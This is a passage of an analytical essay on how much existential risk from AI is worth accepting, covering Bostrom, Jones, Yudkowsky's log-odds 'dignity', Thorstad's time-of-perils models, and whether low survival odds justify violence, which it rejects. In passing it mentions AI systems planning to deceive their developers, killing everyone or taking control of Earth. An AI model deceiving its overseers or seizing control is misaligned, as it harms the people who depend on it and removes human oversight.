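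Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would justify more patience, and so would progress in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing cryonic methods already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone signs up. Research on ageing has been slow, but AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. The same prospect could equally be a reason to build AI for medicine and leave superintelligence until later.

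### Who gets to agree to the operation?

Patients normally decide whether to have surgery, but Bostrom never mentions consent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this shocking in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks most people would not accept a 20% or even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. One could reply that these people are confused and would accept the risk if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he doesn't favour it when the offer of a longer life comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

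He thinks developers should at least have informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a complete ban. He also accuses Bostrom of making it too easy to disown the results. If anyone objects to a reckless conclusion, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one value theory implies. Politicians and AI executives, however, may take the conclusion literally.

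Kulveit had raised a similar point about the surgery analogy. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. One can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. Bostrom also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it useful to ask how people might influence it.

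That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not answer Häggström's demand. Surgeons who operated on a man against his will could not justify it by showing that the operation raised his life expectancy. Building superintelligence is harder to justify in this respect, because one team would be risking the lives of eight billion people at once, most of whom have never heard the odds.

Häggström's own standard also has problems. If 60% of people agreed, the launch would still risk the lives of 3.2 billion others without their consent, many of them children. Informed consent also requires people to know roughly how large the risk is, and experts who have studied it for years disagree enormously. A ban would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. Someone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them can answer that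 a ban would deny those patients a possible cure, whereas a launch could kill people who had refused the risk and were not otherwise in immediate danger.

### If future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he considered everyone who might ever live. If humanity could fill much of the universe with good lives, every year of delay would lose an enormous number of them, but extinction would lose them all. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of it, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom later summarized the point by saying that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk.

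The timing rule gives very different launch dates under the two perspectives. Waiting is bad for people now alive because 2.5% of them die each year. On the total view, those deaths matter little compared with the long-run future, and the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, and that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. On the total view, developers should then wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%, by which time about 61% of the people now alive would have died of ordinary causes. On a person-affecting view, they should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of nearly 19%.

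The result changes if other dangers are greater. With a 1% chance each year that something else destroys humanity, the total view would favour launching after about 17 years, at a risk of just under 9%. The result would also change if an AI that killed everyone might leave a valuable civilisation of its own.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones, in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the risk against higher incomes rather than longer lives. In his model, AI makes the economy grow much faster but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. A planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing must decide how many years to use it before switching it off for good.

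In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption, so a 1% risk of death is about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since AI adds 10%, the planner should use it.

As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them and their lives are worth more in dollars, so at some point the risk outweighs the growth. When that happens depends on how quickly money loses its value:

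- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the value of a year of life rises from six times yearly consumption to ten after 40 years. The planner then stops. People are about 55 times as rich, if they are still alive, and the total chance of extinction over the 40 years is 33%.
- If money loses its value faster, so that each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years. People are 57% richer, and the total chance of extinction is about 4%.

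If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would never switch the AI on, because a 2% risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption. The answer therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows, including the risk itself.

Jones also considers AI that lowers the death rate. As Bostrom notes, this greatly increases the total risk the planner should accept. A rich person gains little from more wealth but would still gain a lot from not dying of cancer. Longer lives can therefore justify risks that more wealth cannot, and someone who expects AI to bring growth but few cures should accept far less risk than Bostrom's tables suggest.

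## What to aim for when survival looks unlikely

Bostrom and Jones ask how much risk people should accept, which assumes that people can still choose. In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky assumed that this choice was nearly gone. He wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that nobody was on course to prevent it, so MIRI's new strategy would be to help humanity "die with dignity".

MIRI had not worked out how to align a powerful AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected nobody else's methods to work in time. He thought research on the inner workings of AI systems might at best let an employee warn that a system could be planning to deceive its developers. The managers would carry on anyway, because they would have no known way to fix the problem, no proof that the system would act on the plan, and rivals close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he thought Facebook's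 laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

It is hard to keep working on something that will almost certainly fail. If the chance of survival is one in a million, doubling it still leaves 0% after rounding. Yudkowsky therefore proposed measuring effort by humanity's log odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of progress. He called these bits dignity. A species that saw the danger and seriously tried to survive would die with more dignity than one that never noticed it. He did not mean that people should accept death calmly, since giving up would lower the odds.

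Yudkowsky published the post on April Fool's Day and ended it by teasing readers about whether it was a joke. Jeffrey Ladish writes in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he has heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

### What one bit is worth

If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in bits are log₂(p/(1 − p)). A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Adding one bit doubles the odds to 2 to 99, a chance of 2/101, or about 2%. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and adding one bit makes them 2 to 1, a chance of about 67%.

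| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

For small changes, the gain in probability per bit is about 0.69 × p(1 − p), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends, so a small fraction of a bit adds about 25 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to his own effort. He had worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when he thought the odds were near even, and in 2022 he allowed himself to work somewhat less hard.

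Bits from separate efforts add up, provided that the efforts don't duplicate each other. Starting from 1%, seven bits bring the chance to 56%. The first adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, although each doubles the odds. Someone who looks only at the project that contributed the first bit could easily conclude that it was pointless. Yudkowsky told readers not to get their hopes up about this, because he expected a few more bits of progress, more bad news, and then extinction.

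Log odds also let people agree on how much a discovery helps even if they disagree about the level of danger. Learning the first digit of a combination lock makes a random guess ten times as likely to succeed, whether the lock has three digits or ten. An optimist who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and a pessimist who puts it at 99% might likewise agree that a discovery in alignment research improves the log odds of survival by one bit. That would lower the optimist's estimate of the risk to 11% and the pessimist's to 98%.

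They would be right to agree under a simple model. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of alignment research exceeds some threshold, and the chance of that follows the S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(q − t)/s)), where q is the expected quality, t the threshold and s the amount of uncertainty. The log odds of survival, using natural logarithms, are then (q − t)/s. Each unit of quality adds 1/s to the log odds however high the threshold is, so two people can disagree about t and still agree on how much the discovery added. But they have to agree about s, and real progress may not follow this curve. For example, a method that needs three others nobody has invented might add nothing for years.

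### When log odds and probability disagree

Log odds always rise when probability rises. If the chance of survival is known to be 1%, and three projects would raise it to 1.5%, 2% and 3%, probability and log odds rank the projects in the same order. When the starting point is known, switching between the two measures changes only how the gains feel.

When a plan's results are uncertain, maximising the average log odds of survival can mean choosing a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan is certain to give a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second gives a 0.55% chance overall, so people who want to survive should choose it. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so anyone maximising average log odds would choose the first.

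Such a person would also have a reason to avoid information. A free test that revealed whether the second plan's chance was 0.1% or 1% would lower the average log odds by 0.8 bits, even though it killed nobody and might help people plan. Log odds are therefore a poor final goal but a better short-term guide, as in gambling. A gambler who expects many more bets stakes only a share of the money on a slightly favourable one, aiming to multiply the money steadily. If humanity will have many later chances to multiply its odds, collecting bits is sensible until the odds are good enough for single percentage points to matter.

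The disagreement matters more when people are unsure how bad things are. A funder might be 95% confident in a grim model with a 0.1% chance of survival and give 5% to a milder one with a 50% chance. Project A adds one bit if the grim model is true and nothing otherwise. Project B adds half a bit if the milder model is true and nothing otherwise.

Project A yields 0.95 bits on average and project B only 0.025, so a funder counting bits would pick A. But A raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points (95% of the step from 0.1% to 0.2%), while B raises it by 0.43 (5% of the step from 50% to 58.6%). A funder who wants to raise the chance of survival as much as possible should therefore pick B. A small gain in bits adds about 250 times as much to the chance of survival in the milder model as in the grim one, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 in the milder model and about 0.001 in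 the grim one.

### Planning for a convenient world

This result seems to permit the reasoning Yudkowsky warned against. A researcher notices that her favourite plan can work only if, say, AI progress slows down. She reasons that everyone will die anyway if it doesn't, so she may as well assume it will. Yudkowsky called this stepping out of reality into a world that is easier to save.

One problem is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If the researcher makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world with about a 0.03% chance of existing. Yudkowsky argued that even if expected value justified staking everything on one improbable assumption, a person could do this only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count of their assumptions.

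A plan that relies on a convenient assumption can also do harm if the assumption is false. Suppose the assumption has a 10% chance of being true, and the plan raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points if it is true but lowers it by two if it is false. Overall, the plan lowers the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who considers only the cases where the assumption holds will not notice this. Even a harmless plan uses people and money that could have gone to work that is useful in more cases.

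Yudkowsky also thought that plans in an untested field turn out worse than they look. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that seemed sure to work, and 0% to one that seemed to have a 40% chance. The 0% figure can't be right, since it would leave almost nothing worth trying. But it is plausible that estimates should be lowered, because people tend to overlook ways their own plans could fail.

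The funder who chose project B avoided the researcher's mistake. The funder still believed the grim model was 95% likely, but noticed that money would achieve more if it was false. If project B had made things worse under the grim model, the funder would have subtracted that harm from the project's expected benefit. This distinction is much harder to see after three years of working on project B.

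In Yudkowsky's account, people in the worlds that survive kept working on the problem as it appeared to be, rather than betting on a particular miracle. When some part of their picture turned out to be wrong in a helpful way, they had the skills and resources to take advantage of it. This favours work that stays useful under many assumptions, such as training researchers or understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

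### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival. He objects to the slogan "dying with dignity" because it reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, which he finds demotivating.

Ladish prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. The player should instead identify their outs, which are the cards or failures by the opponent that could still lead to a win, and play as if one of them will come. In AI, Ladish thinks this may mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as alignment methods, very talented researchers or policies that would allow more time.

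He says that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. He also rejects betting on comfortable improbabilities, but he allows people to work on one part of a plan while doubting that the rest will happen. The arithmetic supports this. If survival needs four independent things, each 30% likely, the chance of getting all four is 0.8%. Raising any one of them to 60% doubles that chance, so someone can work on that one without pretending that the other three will happen.

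Several readers who discussed *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought that playing to your outs differed in substance from dying with dignity. A card player can count the outs because the deck is known, but people facing advanced AI can't, and by playing to the outs they have thought of, they may ruin others they never noticed. If a bold move wins 2.5% of the time and a cautious one preserves five ways to win at 1% each, a player who can think of only one of the five will make the bold move and halve the real chance of winning. One reader compared the better approach to tidying up a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are.

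Another reader pointed out that the slogan leaves out the price. In a game the worst win beats the best loss, so a player should take any out there is. In life, a drastic measure that improves the chance of survival by 2% might be worth a great deal of suffering, while the same measure might not be worth it for 0.02%. The objection applies equally to dignity if that is the only thing anyone counts. (Whether long odds could ever justify force or breaking ethical rules is a further question.)

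Ladish answered that too few people were trying to find good plans, and that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were sapping the researcher's motivation. A reader on the other side thought people should face the likelihood of death early, so that their first panic doesn't come just as a surprising opportunity appears. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which slogan leads to better work. People who knew the odds perfectly would take the same actions under either slogan. When the odds are uncertain, "outs" can encourage recklessness and "dignity" can encourage resignation, and which danger is greater probably depends on the person.

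### What Yudkowsky and MIRI say now

Yudkowsky now argues more for political action than he did in 2022. In their 2025 book, he and Soares still expect superintelligence to kill everyone, though they give no probability, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. MIRI, which once worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, now tries mainly to persuade governments and the public that a halt is necessary.

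The change makes sense in terms of log odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival is 1% in a race to superintelligence and 50% under a treaty, and that the chance of getting a treaty is 10%. The overall chance of survival is then 5.9%. Research that doubled the odds of survival in the race, a gain of one bit, would raise this by about 0.9 percentage points. Raising the chance of a treaty from 10% to 12% would add slightly more. A pessimist about alignment can therefore put most of their effort into politics even if they think politics will probably fail too.

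### Survival or an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's earlier, simpler rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) presents it as a guide for people who want to do good without favouring their own time or the people close to them.

Maxipok and dignity give the same ranking if the starting chance is known and "survival" means avoiding existential catastrophe. They differ if survival means only that some people stay alive. For example, if an AI kept people in a reserve forever, they would be alive, but an existential catastrophe would still have happened. Greenblatt expects many takeovers to leave survivors, so much of the probability could lie in outcomes that count as survival under one meaning but not the other.

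*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok with a case in which new bioweapons give small terrorist groups a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if a free future in which humanity survives is worth 1, the future is worth 0.99 on average without the government and 0.95 with it.

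The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if people avoid it, with subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for acting:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The government gains 0.01 from the first part and loses 0.05 from the second. Maxipok leaves out the second part, which is the main focus of MacAskill's work on better futures.

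That would be harmless if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because then no action could change a future's value much without moving it from one category to the other. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely scenarios fall into two such categories. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that they do. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might divide space between them, with some using their shares well and others badly, so the future could end up with any fraction of its possible value.

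One reader commented on the page for *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, that Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can fail in an invented case and still serve people better than its rivals, so the critics would have to show that people would do better overall by following some other rule. The same reader suspected that most ways of making a bad decision permanent would leave less than a tenth of the possible value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another reader noted that the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values should shape it.

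I think the criticism is sound when survival is likely, but weaker when it is unlikely. The world government is worth having if it removes a risk of extinction greater than 5%. If it prevented a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.95 despite the loss of freedom. Following maxipok therefore leads to the smallest mistakes in the situation Yudkowsky describes, as long as survival requires only a modest loss of value and not something like a permanent tyranny that makes life miserable.

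### Thorstad's challenge

All these aims assume that surviving this century would secure enormous value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the danger is high have less reason to assume this than people who think it is low.

His simplest model has three assumptions. Each century of human life has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. And humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

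v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk, the whole future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. Anyone who survives this century has that century plus an unchanged future, worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The action raises the chance of getting there by f × r. Its value is therefore

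f × r × v/r = f × v.

Here, the value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how large the risk was. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century on average. The first saves the future in ten cases out of a hundred, and that future is worth five centuries. The second saves it in only one case out of a hundred, but that future is worth 50 centuries.

Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. The essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog gave a looser limit of five centuries for a risk of 20% per century. That limit is the value of the whole future once this century is safe, including four centuries that people could already expect.

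With ten billion people alive, even one century contains a trillion years of life, so cutting the risk by 10% is worth 100 billion years of life. But tiny reductions no longer have astronomical value. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth about one year of life, and a small donation to a health charity could do better. If surviving this century guaranteed a billion-year future, the same cut to a 20% risk would be worth about two million years of life.

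Assuming that later centuries will be better makes reducing risk more valuable, but more so for optimists, who think the risk is low. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at the higher risk and 49,950 at the lower. Even cutting the risk in every century does surprisingly little for a pessimist. With a 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth just over half a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

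### Why the danger has to pass

Astronomical value returns if risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Following Carl Sagan, people call this the time of perils. Let it last N centuries, this one included, and let the later risk be s per century. The safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s when it begins, and the value of cutting this century's risk by f is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s.

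The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed one century. The second covers the safe future, which people reach only if they survive the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table below gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the risk during the time of perils is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
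| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(A draft of Thorstad's paper has 160 instead of 16 in the text for the middle case, but his table and formula give 16.)

He compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, and might as well enjoy it.

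So the pessimist needs a reason to expect the danger to pass quickly. Thorstad considers three and finds none convincing:

- **Growing wisdom.** Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will mature. Thorstad asks how this would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. A united world would care about everyone's safety, for example, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would raise the importance of safety by at most twentyfold.
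- **Growing wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model implies that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Countries may also spend too little on a benefit that they share with everyone else.
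- **Settling space.** Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand this century. A superintelligence that controlled the Earth would hardly leave a Martian colony alone.

### Replies to Thorstad

Ord's estimate of one in six covers the period to 2100, and a person can accept it without expecting the 40th century to be as dangerous. Thorstad knows this, so he asks for evidence that the risk will fall. But his objections don't settle whether it will, and that uncertainty is enough to change the result. Someone who gives just a 10% chance to the bottom left case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 16 centuries instead of a tenth of a century.

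*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related reply, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk could be much smaller than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity can expect either 1,000 or 10,000 more years, an average of 5,500. That average corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

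This second point matters when an action removes a fixed amount of risk, such as the risk from one particular asteroid. Removing one percentage point is worth about ten years of human life using Stern's figure and 55 using the average. The point doesn't affect Thorstad's main formula, because f × v is the same at any constant risk.

A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a version of Thorstad's argument for an online forum, defended part of Aschenbrenner's model. The reader suspected that the model's result depends mainly on safety research lowering risk exponentially and fast enough, and hardly at all on population growth. If so, the dispute is about how productive safety research will be, which people could partly study by looking at past technologies.

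Thorstad mentions the most important reply for AI in a footnote but sets it aside. An aligned superintelligence might itself end the time of perils by giving humanity the means to control every other danger. There would then be only one dangerous transition, so N is 1 and the value of the safe future is multiplied by f × r. In that case, the higher someone thinks the risk is, the more they should value a given proportional cut, up to the point where disaster is nearly certain. In general, the second term is largest when r is 1/N, so someone who expects ten dangerous centuries should find the cut most valuable if the risk in each is about 10%.

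Yudkowsky's picture is close to this single transition. At a 1% chance of survival, one bit of dignity removes only about a hundredth of the risk. That would be worth a hundredth of a century if risk stayed constant, or a hundredth of everything that follows if success made the future safe. The assumption that success would bring safety is convenient for anyone who works on alignment, and it could prove false if a dictator controlled the aligned AI. People who rely on it should therefore give it a probability and not treat it as part of what "survival" means.

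Thorstad's paper shows that the case for the astronomical value of reducing existential risk depends on optimism about later centuries. Vanderbilt University announced the paper in 2023 under a headline that is easy to misread, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*. Being hopeful doesn't make the world safer, and nobody should lower an estimate of the danger because a lower one would make the work more valuable. Thorstad grants that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for people alive today, and his models give little reason to doubt that.

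## Whether low odds of survival justify extreme measures

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might conclude that almost any attempt to stop it is worth making, whoever gets hurt. The argument has three premises:

1. Unless somebody takes drastic action, AI will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. An act that costs many lives or breaks ordinary moral rules would make survival more likely.
3. When everyone's life is at stake, making survival more likely justifies such an act.

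The acts in question range from lying to the public to risking a nuclear war. Hardly anyone who fears extinction defends the whole argument that low odds of survival justify such acts. People who think the danger is imaginary bring it up more often, as a taunt. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in April 2026 of people telling the worried that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would already have turned to violence. People who say this assume that violence would work and that nothing except failure could make it wrong.

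### What Yudkowsky has proposed

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormous task, as long as it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was explaining how little he asks of alignment, though out of context the remark sounds like a plan to gamble with a billion lives. He did not demand proof of safety or an AI that shared human values exactly, and he would count the problem as solved if anyone survived. He also thought that developers who could make an AI less than certain to kill everyone could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

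The enormous task would be what he calls a pivotal act, one that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

Even so, his minimum standard would permit a terrible gamble, a 49% chance that everyone dies. That is about 3.9 billion deaths on average, half as many as certain extinction would cause but nearly five times as many as a 10% chance of extinction. The gamble makes sense only to someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but everyone else would have to take it too.

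In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He asked governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a limit on computing power that fell as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the states that had signed should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, because preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear war.

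*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, also calls for a treaty. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers this drastic response the defining feature of their outlook. MIRI has published a draft treaty, which Yudkowsky summarises in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Countries would gather the expensive chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacentres and use them only under international supervision. Yudkowsky argues that if North Korea stole chips and built a secret datacentre, the United States and China should first warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but thinks the strike should go ahead despite that risk.

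Opponents have accused him of wanting to attack datacentres with nuclear weapons. He calls this a fabrication and says there would be no reason to do it. In the discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, however, a reader quoted an old interview in which he imagined a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another reader quoted his retraction, in which he apologised and said he had been picturing a world that had survived, rather than recommending a policy.

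In the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, readers also disagreed about whether the Time essay called for violence. Defenders compared the plan to treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, which states also back with force. Critics answered that Yudkowsky would bomb countries that had never signed, and that nobody enforces existing arms treaties by risking a nuclear exchange. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The critics are right that the plan goes well beyond normal practice, although that doesn't settle whether it would be worth the danger.

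Suppose that enforcing the ban added five percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Enforcement would then kill 200 million people on average, so the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to save more people than it killed. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should therefore reject the ban, but someone who puts it at 10% and expects the ban to remove most of that risk should support it. One reader of the Time essay thought the plan reasonable if doom was over 99% likely and "absolutely insane" if it was less than 20% likely, but on these figures the 20% cutoff is too high. If enforcement instead added 20 percentage points to the chance of war, it would kill 800 million people on average, as many as a 10% risk of extinction.

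### How sure anyone can be of extinction

The claim that extinction is nearly certain is conditional. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is inevitable if somebody creates superintelligence before anyone solves alignment. They want a treaty to prevent this, so even their view doesn't imply that everyone will die unless someone commits an atrocity.

Other supporters of a ban are less certain what would happen without one. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in January 2026 that extinction was not guaranteed but could be more likely than not. He still considers an international ban the main thing people must do now (Krueger 2026). Irving's estimate of about 50% is similar.

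What a desperate person could justify depends heavily on whether extinction is 50% or 99% likely. Suppose an act would kill one billion of the world's 8 billion people and raise everyone else's chance of survival by one percentage point. If extinction were otherwise 99% likely, the act would reduce expected deaths from 7.92 billion to 7.86 billion, because nearly all its victims would have died anyway. If extinction were 50% likely, the same act would increase expected deaths from 4 billion to 4.43 billion. Someone who mistook the second situation for the first would believe he was saving lives but would cause 430 million extra deaths on average.

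Given this kind of uncertainty, one reader of the Time essay sensibly argued that people whose estimates of the risk are far higher than those of most experts should be very cautious about acting on them in extreme ways, even after lowering them to allow for the disagreement. Otherwise they will do things that most experts think are harmful. The reader was less worried about someone recommending an extreme policy to governments, since governments also hear from experts who disagree.

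### When a small gain is really a loss

In his 2022 post about dying with dignity, Yudkowsky denied that breaking moral rules would help. He asked why anyone should give up their ethics if the world would end anyway. He called himself a relatively safe person to be around because he knew of no extreme and unethical act that would save the world.

He thinks people misjudge such acts because they count only the obvious consequences. Someone who considers robbing a bank to help the poor may count the money handed out but forget the chance of arrest, the cost of insuring banks, and the effect on society when people rob banks for good causes. A consequentialist who counts all of these will usually decide against the robbery.

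The same goes for lying about the danger. An imaginary questioner in the post suggests that people could keep the public calm and attract money by pretending there was more hope. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lied, nobody, including other good people, could rely on their word. If a real opportunity then appeared, they would have to persuade everyone they had deceived to trust them and act quickly.

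One reader disagreed and wrote that people should break moral rules if doing so improved the chance of success by even one in 100,000. Others replied that people often misjudge such small improvements, and that breaking the rules may well reduce the chance instead.

The treaty example from the discussion of log odds shows how easily this could happen. In that example, humanity has a 1% chance of survival in a race to superintelligence, a 50% chance under a treaty, and a 10% chance of getting the treaty. If a crime discredited the treaty's supporters and lowered the chance of a treaty from 10% to 9%, the overall chance of survival would fall by 0.49 percentage points, which is 490 times the improvement the reader hoped for. A 1-in-490 chance of such a backlash would cancel the benefit, and nobody can estimate the political effects of a crime that precisely.

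Another reader suspected that people who dislike breaking rules look for hidden costs until they have found enough, then stop. That is a fair warning, and anyone who counts the unexpected harms of a drastic act should look just as hard for unexpected benefits. But the harms would probably outweigh the benefits in this case because, as a participant in the discussion of Ladish's post pointed out, it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

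That participant feared that telling people to "play to their outs" would persuade a few of them that dangerous plans were necessary. Ladish agreed the concern was legitimate and shared Yudkowsky's opposition to unethical acts. But he noted that people drawn to rash, destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is limited comfort, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995.

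The danger grows when many people decide separately. Suppose 100 people each consider an act that would make things worse, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their mistakes are independent and anyone who reaches that conclusion acts on it, the chance that at least one of them acts is 99.4%. With a 1% chance of error each, the chance would still be 63%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits. If the same 100 people decided by majority vote, they would almost certainly reject the act.

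### State force and private violence

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026).

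Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three days later. He admits that a treaty, like every law, rests on force, but argues that people can learn what a law requires and avoid the penalty by obeying it. They can't be sure of avoiding private violence, because it comes from an unknown number of people whose rules nobody can learn.

His main argument is that private violence could not stop superintelligence. A ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in any other country. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close his own laboratory, his employers would replace him. If one company failed, its rivals would buy its chips. If the researcher about to make the next advance stopped working, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather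 than save 5% of humanity.

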